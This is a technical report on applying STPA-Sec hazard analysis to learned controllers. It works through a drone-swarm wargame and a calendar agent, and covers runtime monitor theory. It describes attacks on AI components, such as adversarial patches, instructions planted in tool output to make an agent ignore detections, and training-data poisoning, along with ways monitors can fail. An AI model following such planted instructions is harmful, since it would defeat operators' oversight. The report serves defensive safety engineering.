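# Deriving security constraints for learned controllers from STPA-Sec loss scenarios

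## STPA-Sec, learned controllers and the example used throughout

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause serious harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Engineers have applied it to aircraft, cars, nuclear plants and medical devices. STPA-Sec applies the same method to systems that an adversary may attack. Both treat safety as a control problem. One part of the system issues commands, another carries them out, and information returns to the first. Harm occurs when this loop fails to keep the system within its limits.

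In older methods, an analyst estimates how often each part of a system fails and combines the estimates into a figure for the whole. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for STPA practitioners, argue that software has undermined this approach, because a system can now cause a loss with every part working as specified. One of their cases is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to cut the descent engines on touchdown, using very sensitive sensors in the landing legs to detect it. Those sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This effect was known, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface although no part had failed.

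### The four steps

Each definition here uses Leveson and Thomas's example of the automatic wheel brakes on an airliner. A brake control unit applies the brakes on landing if the pilots have armed it. The unit is conventional software, so programmers wrote its rules.

The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome the stakeholders will not accept, here death or injury. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, here an aircraft that slows too little after landing. The two are separate because designers can control hazards, in this case through the braking, but not outside conditions such as the embankment beyond the runway. A hazard never names a component, because writing down a cause such as "brake failure" this early tends to hide the other causes. Negating each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. Here, the aircraft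 must slow at a set rate within a set time of touching down.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. The pilots are at the top, the brake unit is below them and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. Commands ("arm", "brake") go down the page and feedback (wheel speed, weight on the wheels) goes up. An arrow shows only that a channel exists. The later steps cover whether the message arrives and whether the recipient acts on it.

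Every controller in the diagram contains a control algorithm, the rule that picks the command, and a process model, its representation of the thing it controls and the surroundings. For the brake unit, the process model includes whether the aircraft has landed, and the algorithm is roughly "if armed and landed, brake". For a pilot, the process model is a mental picture, and the algorithm is training and procedure. A sound algorithm with a wrong process model still produces a wrong command. Cutting the engines after landing was the right rule for the lander, but its process model wrongly indicated that it had landed.

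In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four types of unsafe control action (UCA). A UCA is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context.

| Type | Example from the brake unit |
|---|---|
| Command not given | The unit is armed, the aircraft is rolling out after landing, and the unit does not brake |
| Command given | The unit brakes during a normal take-off |
| Command given too early, too late or out of order | The unit brakes too long after touchdown |
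| Command stopped too soon or held too long | The unit releases the brakes before the aircraft is down to taxi speed |

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. Too little braking, or braking on one side only, counts as a type of "command given". The context is the most important part of a UCA, because no designer would include a command that was always unsafe. It must describe the actual conditions ("during a normal take-off"); the controller's mistaken beliefs about them belong with the causes. Because STPA considers the worst case, a UCA stays on the list even if a backup exists, regardless of how likely it is. The analyst inverts each UCA to get a constraint on one controller, such as "the unit must not brake during a normal take-off".

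The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which are causal explanations of why a UCA occurs or why a correct command has no effect. For example, on a wet runway the wheels may slide over the water and hardly turn, so the unit receives no sign of touchdown, its process model still has the aircraft in the air, and it does not brake. In another scenario, the unit sends the brake command, but an earlier command has switched the wheels to an alternate braking mode that bypasses the unit. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing only individual factors, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", because a list doesn't show how the factors combine.

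### From threats to vulnerable states

Security work often starts by asking who might attack, by what route, and which barrier would stop them. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed STPA-Sec to shift attention from threats as the immediate cause of a loss to the structure that allowed the system to enter a vulnerable state. An analyst can list the states the system must never enter without knowing anything about the attackers.

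In practice, STPA-Sec keeps the losses, hazards, control structure and UCAs of STPA and adds questions to the scenario step. The analyst asks how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read each command and each piece of feedback, and whether an adversary could have planted a flaw in the control algorithm. In the wet-runway example, an attacker could give the brake unit the same wrong process model as the water did by faking a low wheel speed, flooding the channel so that the reading arrives late, or cutting power to the sensor.

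Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) state in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, that the primary difference is malicious intent, and that fixing the flaw may therefore prevent both. The "may" matters because a fix that makes a failure rare can be good enough against weather, such as a wet runway, but nearly worthless against an attacker who can study the braking logic and look for the remaining cases. Worst-case reasoning therefore suits security, but it puts a heavier burden on the resulting constraints.

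### What changes when the controller is learned

A learned controller, such as a perception network, a control policy or an agent built on a language model, makes decisions using trained weights. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner et al., 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman stands in for an unmanned aircraft but carries a safety pilot who can take control at any time. The network's policy maps observations to actions. Engineers write a reward, and training produces the mapping by adjusting the weights over thousands to millions of simulated interactions to increase that reward.

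When an algorithm has misbehaved, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst ask whether the implementation departs from the specified algorithm or whether the specification itself is wrong. For the brake unit, an engineer can compare the code with the specification. A trained network has an implementation but no such specification, so the analyst can't separate the two questions as STPA requires.

The process model becomes just as hard to inspect. With the brake unit, an analyst can start from the duty to brake on landing, see that this depends on whether the aircraft has landed, and then identify the feedback that shows it, which is weight on the wheels. A vision network has no variable labelled "unidentified person". Whatever serves that purpose is spread across activations that no one designed.

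Testing is a slow substitute for a specification. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying an autonomous controller by traditional methods may need hundreds of billions of hours of tests. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) instead describes DeepSTPA, a variant of STPA that models the machine-learning component in the control structure layer by layer. This gives the analyst more places to look for a cause, but it is hard to see how it would supply the missing statement of what each layer should compute.

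Agents built on language models are a partial exception, because people can read part of their process model. The agent's instructions, the conversation so far and the results its tools have returned are all plain text. But people cannot tell from the weights what the agent will do with that text.

Walsh and colleagues list three attack routes that traditional cyber-physical systems did not have, each entering the control loop at a different place.

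- Crafted inputs. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that someone has optimised to make a classifier err. The camera works and the image is accurate, so the fault lies in the interpretation. STPA already has a heading for correct feedback that a controller misreads. In the brake unit, wheel speed can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid function works, and an engineer can find that misreading by going through the logic. With a network the attacker finds misreadings by search, and the defender has no logic to go through.
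- Injected instructions. In a control structure, commands run down and feedback runs up. A language model receives both as text. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the mechanism: agent software often appends the output of a tool to the model's context, where it can influence all later reasoning. A sentence planted in a document can then arrive as feedback and work as a command, from a controller that appears nowhere in the diagram.
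- Poisoned training data. Here the attacker changes the control algorithm itself, before the system goes into service. A diagram of the system in operation does not show this route at all. Leveson and Thomas draw a separate control structure for development, and that is where the poisoned data come in.

The older routes remain open too. An attacker can still jam a radio link or fake a satellite position.

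The early steps of STPA still work fairly well for learned controllers. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) analysed a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, which run to more than 100 pages each. The loss was a planning decision made on faulty information, and the hazard was a wrong answer. Schulker wrote 17 UCAs with no apparent difficulty, including one in which the model provides information it is not intended to share.

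Schulker's illustrative constraints are data curation, automated testing and a retraining interval. These are sensible activities, but none of them limits what the model can output on a given day. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to frontier AI systems, derives its system constraints by inverting hazards. One of them requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. This follows the method, which deliberately leaves solutions open at the system level, but it doesn't yet give an engineer anything to build.

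### The drone system

Slides from March 2026 by Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute describe a swarm of drones that watches the perimeter of a military base, supervised by one human operator. They built the case for a wargame in which a blue team used STPA-Sec to defend the system and a red team planned attacks on it. It makes a good running example because its control structure combines two different kinds of learned controller, a vision model and a language-model agent, with conventional parts and a person.

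The table shows that structure. The routing is an interpretation of the labels on the slides' diagram, especially the path of the detections through the tool server. The slides don't mark the flight control system or the tool server as learned, so the natural assumption is that both are conventional software.

| Part | Role | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Supervises the swarm | System status and alerts | Intent (what the swarm should do) |
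| Agent | Turns intent into missions and reports back | Intent, detections, position and status | Mission commands; system status and alerts |
| Tool server | Connects the agent to the other software | Mission commands, detections, position and status | The same items, onwards |
| Flight control system | Flies each drone | Mission commands, position and status | Kinematic commands, which set the drone's motion |
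| Sensors | Observe the ground and the drone's own flight | Physical signals | Sensor data, position and status |
| Vision model | Recognises people and objects | Sensor data | Detections |

Both teams arrived at the same four losses, though they numbered them differently. The blue team's numbering is:

- L-1: loss of life, or injury
- L-2: loss of equipment or property
- L-3: loss of the mission, which is the defence of the base
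- L-4: loss of sensitive information

The blue team also listed seven hazards: a drone comes too close to another object in flight; a drone comes too close to terrain; the system reports hostile activity that is not there; the system misses hostile activity that is there; the system transmits information over an unsecured channel; the system releases information to someone without authorisation; and an adversary captures a drone. The red team added an eighth hazard that the blue team had missed, in which a drone becomes uncontrollable.

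This report repeatedly uses UCA-05 from the exercise, in which the drone issues no alert when an unidentified person is present. Calling this a UCA is slightly irregular by the handbook's conventions, since an alert travels up to the operator and so counts as feedback rather than a control action. The distinction matters little here, because Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who confuses the two will find the same scenarios in the scenario step, under missing feedback, and Hobbs and colleagues count unsafe feedback among their UCAs.

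The other irregularity matters more. The control structure has no box called "drone". An alert reaches the operator only if the sensors register the person, the vision model reports a detection, the tool server passes it on and the agent raises the alarm. An intruder wearing an adversarial patch attacks the vision model, while a planted instruction to ignore detections attacks the agent. A rule that "the drone must issue alerts" doesn't specify what any of these four parts must do. For each attack scenario, the analyst therefore has to work out what each part of the system must do, or be unable to do, so that the attack fails.

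## From a loss scenario to a written constraint

An analyst needs a finished scenario before writing a constraint. Leveson and Thomas show an unfinished scenario in which the brake unit receives no sign of touchdown, and they note that somebody still has to explain why. At that stage, the only constraint the analyst could write is "the unit must receive the touchdown signal", which doesn't tell a designer what to build.

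### Finishing the scenario

To finish the scenario, the analyst writes down the true state, which the UCA already gives as its context, then the information the controller received, and how the controller could have received that information in that state. For the brake unit, the possible causes include the wet runway, a filter that delays the speed reading, and a crosswind landing that produces conflicting indications. For UCA-05, the true state is that an unidentified person is inside the perimeter, the agent has received no detection of one, and the possible causes depend on what the attacker did.

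Leveson and Thomas have the analyst apply the previous section's adversary questions to the control algorithm, the feedback, the command on its way to the process, and the process itself. For example, an attacker can target the process by injecting a command that switches the wheels to the alternate braking mode, so that the unit's later brake command does nothing.

These questions leave a gap when the controller is a neural network. An intruder who wears an adversarial patch does not plant a flaw in the algorithm or alter the feedback, because the camera's image is accurate. An analyst could stretch "tamper with" to cover this attack, but could also go down the list and miss it. For a learned controller, it is safer to also ask whether an adversary could choose an accurate input that the controller will misread.

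The decoy attack, in which attackers create ambiguous signatures to lure a drone off its route, shows why the handbook warns against bare lists of causes. The attack combines an ambiguous signature, which is harmless by itself, with the drone's intended behavior of investigating automatically and the gap that any detour leaves in its route.

### Thomas's four classes of scenario

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responds to practitioners' complaint that the UCA step works well but the scenario step feels ad hoc. In his procedure, the analyst takes one part of the control loop at a time, fixes its input and output, and asks why that part would turn that input into that output. This produces four classes of scenario, one for each part of the loop. The table applies them to UCA-05, treating the agent as the controller and the operator as the recipient of its alert. The attacks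 come from the red team's list in the exercise by Walsh and colleagues, but matching them to classes is an interpretation.

| Class | What goes wrong in UCA-05 | Attack that could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The agent receives a detection of an unidentified person and raises no alert | Prompt injection through the physical environment |
| Unsafe feedback | The person is there, but the agent's inputs do not show an unidentified person | Disguise, adversarial patch, decoy |
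| Unsafe control execution | The agent raises the alert, but it never reaches the operator | Radio jamming |
| Unsafe process behaviour | The alert reaches the operator, who does not act on it | A flood of alerts from across the swarm |

The three attacks that Walsh and colleagues analyzed for this UCA all fall under unsafe feedback. Even an agent that made no mistakes would miss the intruder in each, so improving the agent's instructions or training would not help.

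The class depends on which box the analyst treats as the controller. If it is the vision model, the patch is a case of unsafe controller behaviour, because the model receives a correct image and produces a wrong output. Classifying the scenario for both boxes is worthwhile because each suggests different fixes.

Thomas also changes the order of work. The analyst writes broad scenarios and proposes broad solutions before refining either. In Thomas's Mars lander example, the broad scenario for unsafe controller behaviour is that the software shuts down the engines while its touchdown input correctly shows the lander in the air. This is enough to suggest a rule that the software must not shut down the engines without an active landing indication. Thomas notes that the real software lacked this rule.

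For unsafe feedback, he has the analyst assume that nothing has failed. If the touchdown sensor worked as specified and its output was "landed", then its input must have been vibration above a threshold. The experts then consider what could shake the legs that hard in flight, and their answers include the legs unfolding and the parachute opening. The refined solutions follow from these causes: ignore touchdown signals before a set point in the descent, filter out brief ones, or use a sensor that does not rely on vibration.

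This method depends on being able to work out from the sensor's specification which inputs produce a given output. An engineer can do that for a vibration switch, but nobody can specify which images of a person a vision network will fail to detect. An attacker who optimises a patch needs to find only one such image.

Thomas offers a generic model of a controller to search for causes of unsafe controller behaviour. It covers the controller's responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, mode, and other inputs. The "other inputs" category suits language-model agents well. Thomas points out that it assumes only that one input is correct, and that another input may conflict with it or override it. For example, a detection may correctly report an intruder while a planted sentence tells the agent to disregard detections.

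Thomas lists 14 applications, in fields from nuclear power to online software, and reports that in every one the procedure found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. He developed the method and took part in several of the applications. Only one of the 14 has cybersecurity in its title. He also concedes that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it's unclear whether it takes longer to perform.

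### Writing the constraint

After finishing the scenarios, the analyst returns to the inverted UCA. The constraint keeps the UCA's context unchanged, so a vague context gives a vague constraint. Where a number is missing, Leveson and Thomas leave a placeholder to be filled in later, as in "within TBD seconds after touchdown".

Inverting UCA-05 gives the constraint "the drone must issue an alert when an unidentified person is present". No single component can enforce this, so the analyst traces the causal path from the intruder through the sensors, the vision model, the tool server and the agent to the operator. An attack succeeds only if every step on its path succeeds, so a constraint at any one point can be enough to stop it. The analyst writes one candidate constraint for each point and decides later which to keep.

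A candidate constraint can require a controller to do something under some condition, or it can change the control structure by adding or removing a controller, a command or a piece of feedback. Thomas's prompts cover both. Removal is easy to forget. For example, removing the drone's ability to investigate signatures autonomously would end the decoy attack, but it would give the operator more work.

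Each candidate then needs six entries. The list is a working convention and not part of STPA-Sec.

- The responsible part. This should be one box, because if two teams share a duty each can assume that the other has covered it.
- What that part observes. A rule about unidentified people is empty if the part has no means of identifying anybody.
- The threshold at which it must act.
- The response time, counted from the moment the threshold is crossed.
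- The fallback, for when the observation is missing or the part cannot act.
- The assumption about the attacker on which the constraint relies. Whoever tests the system will attack this first.

The analyst should also write a second-level constraint, which covers what happens if the first one fails. Leveson and Thomas use the form "if the hazard occurs, then", followed by what must happen to prevent or limit the loss. For example, if two aircraft violate minimum separation, the system must detect this and take measures to prevent a collision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also pairs its constraints. It first requires that safeguards match the deployed model's capabilities. If the capabilities exceed the safeguards, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the current ones can cover.

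Both examples concern whole systems, but the form works just as well for a single part. The difficulty is detecting a violation. If the vision model misses a person wearing an adversarial patch, a second-level constraint that relies on the model's own output to detect the miss will never trigger. The evidence of a violation has to come from a source that the same attack does not affect.

### UCA-05 worked through

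Walsh and colleagues list the attacks and the blue team's mitigations, but they don't write out constraints. The constraints in the table are therefore illustrative derivations, and all the numbers are placeholders.

| | Disguise | Adversarial patch | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The system must not raise alerts for friendly troops, so intruders dress as friendly troops | Intruders wear a pattern that makes the vision model miss them | Attackers create ambiguous signatures; the drone leaves its route to investigate, and intruders cross where it should have been |
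| Blue team's mitigation | AprilTags to identify friendly troops | Considered adversarial training and input processing | None |
| Candidate constraint | Every detected person counts as unidentified until the system reads a valid tag | A moving body that the vision model does not report must still cause an alert | The drone must not stray so far, or for so long, that an intruder could cross unseen |
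| Responsible part | Tool server | Tool server, with a new direct alert to the operator | Flight control system for distance; a new coverage monitor for time |
| Observes | Detections and tag readings | Detections and a thermal or radar sensor | Drone position; time since a drone last saw each stretch |
| Threshold | No valid tag | Human-sized moving return for 2 seconds with no matching detection | 225 metres off route; 90 seconds unobserved |
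| Response time | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | Immediate refusal of the command |
| Fallback | An unreadable tag counts as no tag | If the extra sensor fails, tell the operator that only the camera is working | Return to the route and pass the signature to the operator |
| Assumption | Intruders have no valid tag | The patch does not hide the body from the extra sensor | Nobody can cross in under 100 seconds; the position reading is true |
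| If violated | If guards find an intruder with a valid tag, the operator stops accepting tags | If the two sensors keep disagreeing, a person watches the video | If a stretch reaches 90 seconds, the operator learns which one and sends a drone or a guard |

The disguise attack exploits a duty the designers gave the system, which is to stay silent about its own side. The candidate constraint reverses the default, so that silence requires positive identification. In the exercise, the disguise was defeated by AprilTags, which are printed square markers that a camera can read, somewhat like QR codes. However, an intruder with a good photograph of a tag could print a copy. The constraint depends on the assumption that an intruder has no valid tag, so that assumption needs its own mechanism, such as tags that change daily.

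It also creates a problem elsewhere in the loop, because every soldier who forgets a tag now triggers an alert, and one of the red team's other attacks is to flood the operator with alerts.

For the patch, the blue team considered two measures for the vision model: adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, and input processing, which alters each image before it reaches the network to degrade the pattern. Either may make patches work less often, but neither gives a designer a condition to state and check. The candidate in the table breaks the path at a different point, using a sensor that the pattern was not made to fool. It also needs a new arrow in the diagram, because every alert currently goes through the agent.

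The decoy attack is the most instructive of the three because every component works as intended. The drone leaves its route to investigate something odd, and nothing is left on the abandoned stretch to detect the intruder. The system is flawed because it doesn't limit how far a drone may stray from its route.

The limit follows from the geometry. Suppose the drones watch a strip of ground of depth *w*, and an intruder crosses it at speed *v*. The crossing takes *w/v*. If an alert takes *a* seconds to reach the operator, no stretch may go unobserved for longer than

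*w/v − a*.

An intruder running at 3 metres per second crosses a 300-metre strip in 100 seconds. Subtracting 10 seconds for the alert gives a limit of 90 seconds between passes. If a normal patrol passes each stretch every 40 seconds, a detour may add at most 50. Hovering over the signature takes 20 of those seconds, which leaves 30 for flying out and back. At 15 metres per second, the detour can reach at most 225 metres from the route.

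The distance limit is easy to check but insufficient by itself, because an attacker could lay several decoys, each within 225 metres, and lead the drone from one to the next. The underlying constraint is the 90-second limit on unobserved ground, from which the distance limit is derived. A vehicle at 15 metres per second crosses the strip in 20 seconds, which is less than the interval between normal passes, so the patrol is inadequate against vehicles even without a decoy.

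Two other attacks on the red team's list affect this constraint. One draws two drones away at the same time, which defeats a fallback that relies on the neighbouring drone. The other denies the drones satellite positioning to make them leave their permitted area, which undermines any limit stated in metres from a route. An analyst who records assumptions will notice both problems and can then add a constraint on the position signal.

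### Constraints that no existing part can uphold

Nothing in the drone's control structure tracks when each stretch of ground was last seen. The flight control system has the position of its own drone, and the agent has the missions it issued. Enforcing the 90-second constraint therefore requires a new controller.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, make adding missing controllers a regular part of the method. Every constraint that the designers intend to meet should have at least one controller, and where none exists they design one. The new controller may prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to end in a loss, or reduce the severity of the loss. The designers then take it through the same UCA and scenario steps as the other controllers, because it can fail in new ways.

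Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails and has almost no controls beyond its instructions and the chat service's safeguards. GPT-4o generated candidates and people judged them, which produced 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, and the model suggested 10 to 15 controller designs for each. They took three hazards further. One was that nobody had a central place to monitor performance, and their first answer was a dashboard with automatic alerts. The later STPA steps showed that this was naive, because nothing ensured that an operator looked at the dashboard regularly, recognised problems, or kept looking after too many notifications.

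The drone's coverage monitor has the same weakness if it only puts a warning on the operator's screen. The trail example illustrates a position paper and does not evaluate the method. It included no attacker, nobody independently checked whether the list of hazards was complete, and most of the 50 hazards got no controller. It does show that candidates are now cheap to produce (Hong and colleagues put the cost of analysing all the losses at under two dollars), so judging them is now the main expense.

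Some constraints belong to parts that the diagram omits because they are in development and it covers only operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Five of them cover security. Only two model the development process, and both cover security as well as safety. According to the survey, failures of ordinary software in operation usually reveal enough about their cause, whereas a learned component's failure may originate in its data, training or architecture.

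DeepSTPA, the layer-by-layer variant from the same paper, therefore also adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. In the patch scenario, these loops extend the path back from the intruder's jacket, where the operational diagram starts it, to whoever chose the vision model's training images, so analysts can write a constraint for that person too. The comparison offered for DeepSTPA, on an automatic emergency braking system, looks mainly at how much the control structure covers. A bigger diagram almost automatically yields more UCAs, so this is weaker evidence than a count of real flaws would be.

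All 31 analyses in the survey produced safety requirements. Four also produced test cases, and four produced a new architecture.

### From a requirement to something software can check

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* goes a step beyond requirements. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using tools that list events, change an event and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its notification email reveals the appointment to colleagues. No attacker is involved, though one could cause the same leak deliberately.

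The analysis starts with what stakeholders value and defines a loss for each value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news, so leaks and late notice are both losses. Notification emails must therefore contain only essential details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell the other attendees about every change.

A language model can try to follow these requirements, but no program can check them, because "essential", "private" and "promptly" all call for judgement. The paper replaces them with specifications:

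- All details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. Every email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
- Every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee.

The colleagues are not attending the medical appointment, so its title is withheld from them whether or not anything recognises it as sensitive. Likewise, "promptly" has become an order of events. Both changes replace a judgement with a fact that software can look up, as does changing "unidentified person" to "person without a valid tag". These replacements lose some of the original meaning. For example, some details that attendees may see are still better left out of an email.

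The specifications then go into four tiers of enforcement:

| Tier | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Software always refuses the action | Private data must not flow into an email |
| Mustlist | Software requires the action | After each change, one email per attendee |
| Allowlist | The action proceeds without asking the user | The first notification to each attendee after a change |
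| Confirmation | The user decides | Whether an email may include private information |

The paper limits the confirmation tier to decisions that could lead to a loss, because people who face constant prompts approve them by habit.

Tiers can conflict. For example, a conservative policy in the paper forbids the agent from sending any email once it has listed the calendar's events. But the agent normally has to look at the calendar to find a clash, so this policy would block the notifications that the mustlist requires. A less restrictive option in the paper is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

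All this depends on software being able to identify which data are private and which tools send information out. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has only optional annotations for this. The paper proposes mandatory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data are and how far to trust its output. Software could then block data labelled private from reaching a tool that writes externally, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". Labels on in-house tools are probably reliable, but the paper concedes that somebody would first have to establish trust in tools from an open market.

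To test the idea, the researchers built a model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyser searches exhaustively for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. Without the policies, it quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email address. With the policies, it found no violations, and useful sequences were still possible, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

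The Alloy model is bounded, so the search covers every sequence up to a set size but none longer. The result also assumes that the labels are correct. The policy engine that would intercept a real agent's tool calls was still future work when the paper appeared in 2026. The result shows that the rules are consistent with each other and strong enough within the model, which is worth establishing before anyone writes the engine.

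### Confidentiality and finding attacks

The calendar agent's leak illustrates a common criticism of STPA-Sec, that it does little to help analysts find confidentiality problems. The agent was right to send the email, and it chose the right time and recipients, but the email contained details of another event. An analyst can write this as a UCA ("the agent sends an email containing another event's details"). However, little in the control structure prompts them to look for it, because the structure shows who commands whom and not where data are stored or who can read them in transit.

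Yu, Wagner and Luo made this criticism in 2021, adding that STPA-Sec gives analysts little guidance on identifying security problems. Their alternative, STPA-DFSec, follows the flow of data through the system instead of control. They applied both methods to a digital key for cars and concluded that STPA-DFSec identified information problems more directly. They presented it as an adaptation to use with other forms of STPA, which seems right, because a data-flow diagram alone would give an analyst no particular reason to ask what happens when a drone leaves its route.

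STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017 with an example from the power grid, addresses the lack of guidance on attacks. It links the abstract control structure to the actual equipment and networks, so that an analyst can see which technical vulnerabilities threaten each safety constraint. In the drone system, the arrow from the tool server to the flight control system would become a particular radio and protocol, and the analyst could look up their known weaknesses. The analyst needs a different source for the vision model's weaknesses, since an adversarial patch exploits its trained weights. Walsh and colleagues name MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, among the frameworks that red teams already use.

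Tracing the data through the drone system leads to the radio link, which carries mission commands to the drone and its positions back. An eavesdropper on this link could learn the patrol route, and would then know where to place a decoy and when to start running. One resulting constraint is that the tool server must send missions and positions only over an encrypted link, and if encryption fails, the drone must continue its last mission instead of switching to open radio. Unlike a limit based on the average interval between passes, the 90-second limit would still be sufficient if the eavesdropper succeeded, because it already assumes that the intruder sets off just after a drone has passed.

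## Deciding whether a constraint can be enforced

A finished list of candidate constraints mixes rules that software can guarantee with rules that only state a goal. Flight software can guarantee that a drone stays within 225 metres of its route, because it can refuse commands, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a vision model never misses a person wearing a patch. Computer scientists have worked out much of what one program can enforce by watching another. Their results suit learned controllers well because they don't depend on how the watched program makes its choices.

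### What a monitor can guarantee by halting a program

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that observe a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls work this way, as do the parts of an operating system that check access to files. A monitor of this kind sees one run of the program, and only the part that has already happened. Schneider derived three conditions that any policy must meet if such a monitor is to enforce it:

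- The policy judges each run by itself. There is a test *P* such that the program complies exactly when *P*(σ) is true for every run σ that it can produce.
- A history that fails the test cannot recover. If *P*(τ) is false for a finite history τ, then *P*(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The monitor cannot let a bad history pass in the hope that it will improve, because the program might stop there.
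- Every failure shows after finitely many steps. If *P*(σ) is false, then for some *i* the first *i* steps of σ already fail.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three a safety property. The term is narrower than safety in STPA, since it means only that some identifiable bad event never occurs. "The unit must not brake during a normal take-off" is a safety property, but "The unit must brake at some point after landing" is not, because the unit could still brake however long the aircraft has rolled.

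Schneider writes such policies as state machines. One policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its machine starts in a state that allows everything and moves to a second state when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send halts the program.

An analyst with a long list of constraints can give each one its own halting monitor, because several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all their policies. A monitor for a strict policy also enforces every looser policy that the strict one implies, but it stops some harmless runs. An extreme policy can forbid everything. A drone that never takes off breaks none of the flight constraints in the wargame, but it also fails its mission.

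### Suppressing and inserting actions

Many real monitors do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, modelled monitors called edit automata, which can drop an action the program attempts or add one it did not attempt. They require any monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that the monitor leaves the meaning of compliant runs unchanged.

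An edit automaton can enforce more than a halting monitor because it can delay actions. It can hold back a series of actions while letting the program proceed as if they had succeeded, then release them once the whole series complies, much as a database handles a transaction. For example, the calendar agent from the previous section must follow every change to an event with an email to each attendee. A history that ends just after the change breaks this rule, but the emails would repair it. A halting monitor cannot enforce the rule, because stopping the change would also stop every compliant run that makes one, and after allowing the change it cannot make the agent write the emails. An edit automaton can hold the change until the emails are ready and then release everything, so a change without its emails never takes effect.

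Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for every reasonable renewal property. "Reasonable" means that doing nothing complies and that a program can check whether any finite run complies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property. So is "an agent that does anything must eventually write an audit record", which no halting monitor can enforce.

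A rule that every alert must eventually be acknowledged does not qualify if alerts can overlap. On a busy night, at least one alert may always be outstanding, so a monitor that waited for all of them to be acknowledged would hold everything back forever.

The monitor must also be able to delay the action. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. It also cannot delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens. This rules out the technique for most commands to a moving drone, because a turn made two seconds late puts the drone on a different path. A monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key. For example, it cannot order a drone home if the flight control system accepts only commands signed with the agent's key.

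### Events that a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to enforce a constraint. For example, "nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource" is a safety property, because a violation is detectable as soon as a wait exceeds 60 seconds. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

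Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general test by sorting events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- A delivery must follow each request within three time units, unless the system stops first.

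A monitor can enforce the lockout by observing the failure, counting clock ticks and refusing logins until enough have passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because the history still complies after a request and three ticks, so the monitor has to accept it. The next event may then be a fourth tick, which breaks the rule and which no monitor can refuse.

In general, a monitor can enforce a policy only if every run that breaks the policy does so at an event the monitor could have stopped. Whether a constraint can be enforced therefore depends on where the monitor runs. In the drone system, a check inside the tool server can stop a mission command, while software that reads the server's logs can only report it.

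An analyst can often replace a deadline with a condition on something earlier. The previous section derived a limit of 90 seconds on how long any stretch of the perimeter may go unobserved. A monitor cannot stop the ninetieth second, but it can refuse a detour that would make the drone late. Let *t* be the time since the drone last saw the stretch, *d* the time for flying to the signature and hovering there, and *r* the time for the flight back. The monitor permits the detour only if

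*t + d + r ≤ 90*.

With 40 seconds already used, a signature at the 225-metre limit just passes. One 300 metres away takes 60 seconds, so the monitor refuses the departure. Refusing departures does not bring back a drone that has already left. Something has to issue the return command on time if the agent fails to, and a strong headwind can still make the drone late. The software enforces the condition on departures, but this guarantees the 90-second limit only if the drone can return at the assumed speed.

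### The four types of unsafe control action

These results sort Leveson and Thomas's four types of unsafe control action by the kind of mechanism each one needs. The table splits two of the types because each contains two cases with different remedies. The drone examples are illustrative.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | What blocking achieves | What else the constraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
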